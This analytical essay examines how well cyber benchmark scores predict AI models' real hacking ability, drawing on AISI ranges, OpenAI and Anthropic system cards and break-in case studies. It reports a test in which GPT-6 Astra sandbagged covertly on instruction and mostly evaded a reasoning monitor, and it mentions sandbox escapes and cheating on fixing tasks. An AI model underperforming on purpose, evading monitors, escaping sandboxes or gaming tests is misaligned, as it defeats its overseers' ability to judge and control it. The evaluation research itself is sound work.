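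GPT-5.6 Sol took part in this break-in but never solved Zero Energy. The stronger prototype may have done the difficult work, and a company that processes other people's data on its machines offers openings that Zero Energy didn't have. Even so, a security chief who had read only the Zero Energy result would have overestimated how safe a real company was from agents like these.

Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). The NCSC has since seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but none exploited new kinds of weakness, Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

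### When somebody responds

Almost none of these results came from a network whose defenders were trying to stop the agent.

| Setting | Defences | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | None |
| Zero Energy | Standard controls and automatic protection | None |
| University network | The university's normal controls | Staff knew of the test and approved actions they would normally block |
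| Hugging Face | The company's normal controls | Staff stopped the agents after they had reached data and passwords |

Only Hugging Face had active defenders. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion, but only after the agents had got what they were looking for. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had helped the intruders. It also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days.

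Speed matters when a defender is present, but a fast model and a slow one can get the same score on a test without one. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run with no defender present. Suppose that a security team catches an intruder after 24 hours on average, with the same chance in every hour. An attack that takes *t* hours would finish undetected with probability e^(−t/24). At the models' median times, that probability is 53% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 17% for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, it is 80%. The 24-hour average is invented, and a slow attack may be quieter than a fast one.

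Stealth could matter as much as speed, and the evidence on stealth points the other way. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly everything Irregular measured, but scored 52% on evasion to Sol's 51%. If evasion on narrow challenges reflects evasion on real networks, Astra's advantage over Sol on a monitored network may be smaller than its other scores suggest. Irregular's page doesn't break down the evasion scores, so they are weak support for a general claim.

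Some testers have begun to add defenders. AgentCyberRange's simulated defender reacts to noisy scans, and AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. AISI has also said that its ranges lacked penalties for setting off alerts. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes ranges where an attacking AI and a defending AI operate at the same time. The company argues that static tests "severely underestimate real-world risk," but the missing defender can't be the reason, because adding one can only make the attacker's job harder. Static tests may well underestimate risk for other reasons, such as small budgets.

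### How long a failure lasts

Low scores on realistic tests have gone out of date quickly. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. By mid-November, two models had solved a network that AISI considers significantly harder. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and was already testing Astra in early August, so only one generation of models separates no successes on Zero Energy from success in every completed run.

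AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year.

The gap hasn't closed everywhere. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, and noze reports that it scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the test involved in the Hugging Face incident. These tests are better for finding the limits of current models than any the models have already passed, though in March The Last Ones also looked like a limit.

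### Whether the ranking survives

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzles and on every harder test. The ceiling effect made its lead on the puzzles look small. On the scenarios, its average was more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's, and on Zero Energy it succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

When models have similar puzzle scores, even their order doesn't reliably carry over to simulated networks. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level puzzles, but Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones. The newer checkpoint or chance may explain the reversal.

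Lin and colleagues report the clearest case of a difference between agents that barely showed in puzzle scores. They ran GPT-5 on Cybench in ARTEMIS and in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, and it scored 48.6% and 45.9%, which fit 18 and 17 solves out of 37. On the live university network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, which stopped after just under two hours. The team attributes the small gap on Cybench to chance and hadn't expected much gain there, since ARTEMIS mainly helps with planning and keeping long runs on course. Short puzzles hardly test whether an agent can keep working for ten hours, so the better scaffold's advantage had little effect on the Cybench scores.

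GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also swapped order. In CyAgent, GPT-5 led on Cybench by 45.9% to 35%. On the university network, Claude Sonnet 4 came 14th with 23.6 points and GPT-5 came last. Each had about four valid findings and the team ran each only once, so the reversal may be luck. Still, an 11-point lead on Cybench is larger than many of the differences companies advertise, and here it didn't predict which agent would do better on a real network.

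## Which error matters more when judging risk

Most people who have to judge a model's risk can't test it on a live network first, so they rely on its capture-the-flag score. Some errors in that score overstate the model's real ability, and others understate it. Multiplying rough estimates of these errors together gives some idea of the model's real ability and of which assumption matters most.

### From a 40% score to a break-in

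Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of old, public challenges, with one attempt at each. Two corrections turn that score into a chance of breaking into a real target:

- *Reused challenges: 0.44.* This is the ratio between the live and old scores in *CTFusion* (6.3% and 14.4%), and it is probably too harsh, since the live challenges may have been harder.
- *Transfer to real targets: 0.1.* This value is an assumption. It means that the agent is a tenth as likely to break into a real system as to solve a new puzzle, because the system may have no flaw within reach, comes with no hints and may have someone watching it.

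With the unrounded ratio of 0.4375, the chance per target is

0.40 × 0.4375 × 0.1 = 0.0175,

or 1.75%. The 40% score is about 23 times too high as an estimate of success against one real target.

An attacker with many targets is more likely to break into at least one. If the targets are independent (another assumption), the many-targets formula gives a 40% chance of at least one break-in with 29 targets, the same as the original score, and an 83% chance with 100. For a single well-defended hospital that the attacker has chosen in advance, the chance stays at 1.75%, and even that is too high if the hospital's defences are better than average.

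The assumed 0.1 is at least plausible. In the campaign against online shops, agents got into roughly 8% of the sites they tried. If the agents' model would have solved nearly every puzzle, the transfer value was about 0.08. Comparing real break-ins with scores on old puzzles already accounts for whatever recall added to those scores, so a transfer estimate made this way should leave out the 0.44.

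### Which assumption decides the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the changed values are invented.

| Change | Chance per target | Targets needed for a 40% chance | Chance of at least one break-in among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75% | 29 | 83% |
| Recall added nothing (1 instead of 0.44) | 4% | 13 | 98% |
| Better tools and a larger budget double the score to 80% | 3.5% | 15 | 97% |
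| Transfer is 0.5 | 8.75% | 6 | over 99% |
| Transfer is 0.01 | 0.175% | 292 | 16% |
| All targets share one defence | 1.75% | no number is enough | 1.75% |

The 40% score overstates the chance of breaking into a single target in every row. Even if recall added nothing and better tools doubled the score, transfer would have to reach 0.5 for the chance per target to match the score. But the score understates the chance of breaking into at least one of 100 independent targets in every row except the one where transfer is 0.01.

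Whether the score overstates or understates the danger depends on the number of independent targets. The less the skill transfers to real systems, the more targets it takes before the score understates the danger. As a rule of thumb, a 40% score understates a campaign's chance of success once the number of targets times the chance of success per target passes about 0.5. Recall and better tools matter less here because each changes the result by a factor of about two, while the number of targets can range from one to thousands and nobody knows, to within a factor of ten, how well the skill transfers.

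Uncertainty about transfer also lowers the chance that a campaign against 100 targets produces at least one break-in. If transfer is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the average is still 0.1, but that chance falls from 83% to 56%, because any error in the transfer estimate applies to all 100 targets.

### Clearing a model and declaring it dangerous

People may use a low score to argue that a model is safe to release, or a high score to argue that it needs restrictions. Factors that deflate scores weaken the argument for release, because the model might do much better with more tokens or a better scaffold. Factors that inflate scores don't weaken that argument. If a model scored 5% and had looked up half of its answers, the case for releasing it is stronger. When the score is high, inflating factors weaken the argument for restrictions and deflating factors strengthen it.

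Google DeepMind cleared a model in this way. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%) and solved 12 of the challenges at least once, but none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor help much with a serious one.

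Nobody had published the challenges, so the model could not have recalled their solutions, and recall would only have raised its score, which wouldn't have weakened the reassuring conclusion. A tight budget or a clumsy scaffold could have weakened it by lowering the score. But AISI found that extra budget rarely changed cyber results before late 2025, so the conclusion was probably right. The same 16% score from a late-2026 model would be much less reassuring.

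A low score can be useless for ruling out dangerous ability if the model refused some of the tasks. In its biology tests, OpenAI accounts for refusals by also calculating a score that counts each one as a success. On one set of questions, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%. The same method would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score from 9.4% to 100%, a range too wide to rule anything out, because the model refused in every run where it didn't solve the task.

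Small samples also make scores less reliable. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's Elite challenges, but there were only seven, according to OpenAI's system card. If they are a fair sample, a model able to solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in twenty.

A model might even do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the cases where Astra deliberately missed a question it could answer, compared with nearly all such cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Astra did this only when instructed, and it is unlikely to have held back on the cyber tests,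 where it set records. But a surprisingly low score from a model this capable would need further investigation.

Someone who wants to declare a model dangerous should guard against overstated scores by counting only flags that came from a demonstrated attack on a new challenge. OpenAI did something similar when it distrusted Astra's perfect ExploitBench score and assembled a set of recent browser flaws.

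### How likely the danger has to be

Neither kind of mistake is free. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning precautions against a harmless model, and *M* the cost of missing a dangerous one. If the model is dangerous with probability *d*, taking precautions wastes (1 − d) × F on average, and doing without them loses d × M. Precautions pay when

d × M > (1 − d) × F,

which rearranges to

d > F / (F + M).

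A decision-maker who considers missing a danger 20 times as bad as a false alarm should take precautions whenever the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. This means taking precautions against some models that are very probably harmless.

*M* is the damage that the precautions would prevent, minus what they cost. Suppose an attack would do damage worth 21 and the precautions cost 1. If they prevent all the damage, *M* is 20. If they prevent half, *M* is 9.5 and the threshold doubles to about 10%. Less effective precautions therefore require stronger evidence.

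The harm of missing a dangerous model, relative to that of flagging a harmless one, also determines which errors in the score matter. In an invented example, 20% of new models are dangerous. On an accurate test, 10% of the dangerous models score low and 5% of the harmless ones score high. On a deflated test, 40% of the dangerous models score low, and on an inflated test, 40% of the harmless ones score high.

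| Test | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.6% | 82% |
| Deflated | 9.5% | 75% |
| Inflated | 4.0% | 36% |

With a threshold of 5%, deflation changes the decision, because a low score is enough to clear a model on the accurate test but not on the deflated one. Inflation doesn't change it, because a high score means an 82% chance of danger on the accurate test and a 36% chance on the inflated one, and both are high enough to justify precautions. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and inflation changes the decision instead. Any low score is then enough to clear the model, but a high score on the inflated test no longer justifies precautions.

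Factors that make scores understate ability are the more serious problem if missing a danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm, as seems true for a powerful new model. The disasters that OpenAI plans for include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with losses in the billions. But precautions have drawbacks too. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, and warned users that extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Some of that work is defensive, so a false alarm can weaken security as well as cost money.

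The threshold also depends on the precaution. Extra monitoring is a small burden and makes sense at a low probability of danger, while withholding a model from everyone is justified only at a higher one. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced only that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, but it immediately tightened its security controls and paused internal work that didn't meet them. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that level. Waiting for that conclusion would have left the model under weaker controls for 25 more days.

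A false alarm does even less harm when the danger is coming soon anyway. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release something similar. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 then beat Mythos Preview on a range of CTF tasks, which raised doubts about how much time governments and companies had left to improve their defences. Those scores made GPT-5.5 look closer to Mythos Preview than it was, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than five months after the Mythos Preview announcement. Anyone who hurried to improve their defences in May because of the CTF scores was therefore right to do so, even though the scores were a poor reason.

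### Who thinks the scores mislead, and in which direction

Several groups think that scores make models look too capable. The survey of penetration testing research takes this view of current benchmarks, and PACEbench objects to the guarantee that a flaw exists. Companies that sell security products have made similar complaints. Compagna (2026), of the software security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks and judged its results average overall. The model produced working code for 59.8% of the tasks but a secure fix for only 19.0%. It also had a record number of timeouts and cases of cheating, though it solved four tasks that no earlier model had.

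Those results are a good reason for a company to be cautious about using the model for repairs. They are weak evidence that its hacking scores are too high, because an intruder doesn't have to fix anything. The timeouts may also have lowered the score.

AISI takes the opposite view. It writes that "fixed-budget evaluations can systematically underestimate frontier agentic capability," and warns that people who still treat capability as one fixed score will keep being surprised. AISI has no product to sell, although warning about AI risks is part of its job. Booz Allen and Alias Robotics, which also think common tests understate the risk, both sell cybersecurity services. OpenAI calls its own results a "lower bound." Its incentives are mixed, since an impressive hacking score helps sell a model but a Critical rating delays it.

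A third group thinks public CTF scores are no longer much evidence either way. According to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater's team at Armadin had dismissed them by late 2025 as "totally saturated" and "useless." Armadin sells security testing, so it gains if customers distrust free public tests. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, similarly reports that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Constantin also reports that the US government had given its agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

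Cybench is still useful for testing small models, such as one that someone wants to run on a laptop. A low score is some evidence that such a model is weak at hacking, provided that the budget was generous and the model didn't refuse. The benchmark is less useful for frontier models, because a perfect score shows little about how good they are.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Critics who point to planted flaws and helpful hints are asking how likely a model is to succeed against a given target, which the score greatly overstates in the worked estimate. AISI is asking what a model can do when someone spends more on it. Both can be right about the same score. Their only real disagreement is about how much puzzle-solving ability carries over to a real target, and the evidence on that is still limited.

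### Asking what gets cheaper

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed asking instead which difficult or expensive steps of an attack the model makes easier or cheaper. They argue that defenders can't decide what to do from a score alone. If a model does well on reverse-engineering puzzles, a company still can't tell whether to protect its programs better, change how it responds to break-ins or do nothing.

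The team reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and picked seven typical patterns of attack. They call these a "basket," after the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. For each pattern, they looked for bottlenecks, which are stages where attackers usually get stuck or need the most resources, including time, labour and expert knowledge. They also considered how hard each stage is to repeat against many victims. The team then built its 50 challenges to cover the phases of an attack, including scouting a target and avoiding detection.

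An invented example shows how the answer can differ from a CTF score. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 in labour:

| Stage | Cost without AI | Cost if AI cuts flaw-finding by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and writing the exploit | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Delivering the exploit | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Staying hidden and spreading through the network | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Sorting the stolen data | $3,000 | $3,000 |
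| **Total** | **$20,000** | **$11,000** |

A model that is very good at what most CTF challenges test cuts the cost of this attack by 45%. Further improvement at finding flaws could save only another $1,000. Staying hidden is now the largest cost, so a modest improvement there would matter more than a perfect CTF score.

The change is much larger for someone who could not have found the flaw at any price, because an attack that was impossible for them now costs $11,000. The paper says that some stages used to be "insurmountable" for less sophisticated attackers like these.

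The team found that existing tests paid too little attention to evasion and to keeping access after a break-in. GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor at evasion. If evasion is the bottleneck for attacks on well-defended companies, Astra's gains elsewhere may not make those attacks much cheaper.

This approach needs cost figures that are hard to get, and its results can still be too low because they depend on the budgets and scaffolds used in the 50 challenges. But the results are easier to use, since defenders can see which stages of an attack have become cheaper and spend money there. Similarly, OpenAI now assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs in each of its disaster scenarios, and it looks at whole operations and campaigns instead of single tasks.

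### How developers use the scores

OpenAI has stopped using ordinary CTF scores for its most important cyber decisions. It used to rely partly on its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench to judge whether a model had reached "High," the level below Critical, but it retired both because models had saturated them. For Astra, it used tests of exploit development and reverse engineering, Irregular's results, and trials that its own experts supervised. It still used flags to check success in some tests, such as Sandbox Bench.

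The supervised trials come closest to the definition of Critical. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They could step in for safety and check the results, but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. In one trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

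The browser attack needed the browser to open a malicious file, and the operating system attack needed an ordinary user's account on the machine. The definition of Critical requires working attacks on "many" critical systems, whereas these trials covered two. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although its tests ran without internet access. Someone who wanted proof before acting could reasonably have called this evidence incomplete. Rating the model Critical anyway makes sense if missing the danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

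Anthropic's recent reports also give automated tests a limited role. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them "necessary but not sufficient" for judging biological and chemical risk. For AI research, Anthropic says recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated tasks. It no longer gives such results much weight in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it didn't run those tests for Mythos 5.1. Neither remark is about hacking, but Cybench has likewise become too easy for Anthropic's models.

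Anthropic also seems to keep hacking results separate from its formal thresholds. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's November system card, lists cyber in a different chapter from the evaluations under the company's safety policy. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it reported that the model was better at finding vulnerabilities and escaped test environments less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Finding unknown flaws is closer to what a real attacker needs to do than solving puzzles is.

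In its 2025 paper, Google DeepMind used benchmark results to clear a model, giving them a larger role than either company does now. The difference may be due more to timing than to principle, because a benchmark can still support a conclusion about a model that mostly fails it.

None of this gives outsiders a number to check. OpenAI sets guide values for its biology tests, such as the score of a strong human expert, but mentions none for its cyber tests. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's threshold decisions are "ultimately" a "function of vibes," and asks what biology result would have led to a different decision, though he adds that most of these decisions turn out well. His question applies to hacking too. A company that says in advance what result would change its mind can't later explain away an inconvenient score, whether the test overstates or understates the model's ability.

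### Whether the balance has shifted

Newer models gain more from larger token budgets, so a small, fixed budget now understates their ability more than it used to. The latest models AISI tested kept improving on its narrow tasks at budgets of 100 million tokens and more. No model it tested could finish The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported no completions.

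Puzzle skill also seems to carry over to real products better than before. With Irregular's three narrow areas weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 77% on puzzles and solved 15% of the challenges on real products, a ratio of 0.20. GPT-6 Astra scored 84% and 38%, a ratio of 0.45. If transfer rose from 0.1 to 0.45 in the worked estimate, the chance per target would rise from 1.75% to about 8%, and an attacker would need seven independent targets instead of 29 for a 40% chance of a break-in.

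That comparison is rough because it covers two models from one company, the two sets may count successes differently, and no security team defends a product in a laboratory. But it agrees with Zero Energy, where Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. Scores now overstate success against a single target by less than they used to, and low-budget scores fall further below what a determined attacker could achieve.

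AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a model that is better on average may still be worse at the task a particular attacker needs.

A budget that was generous in 2024 can now produce a low score for a model that would succeed with a larger one. This change is already large enough to matter when deciding whether to clear a model. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model continues to solve harder tasks as its budget grows.
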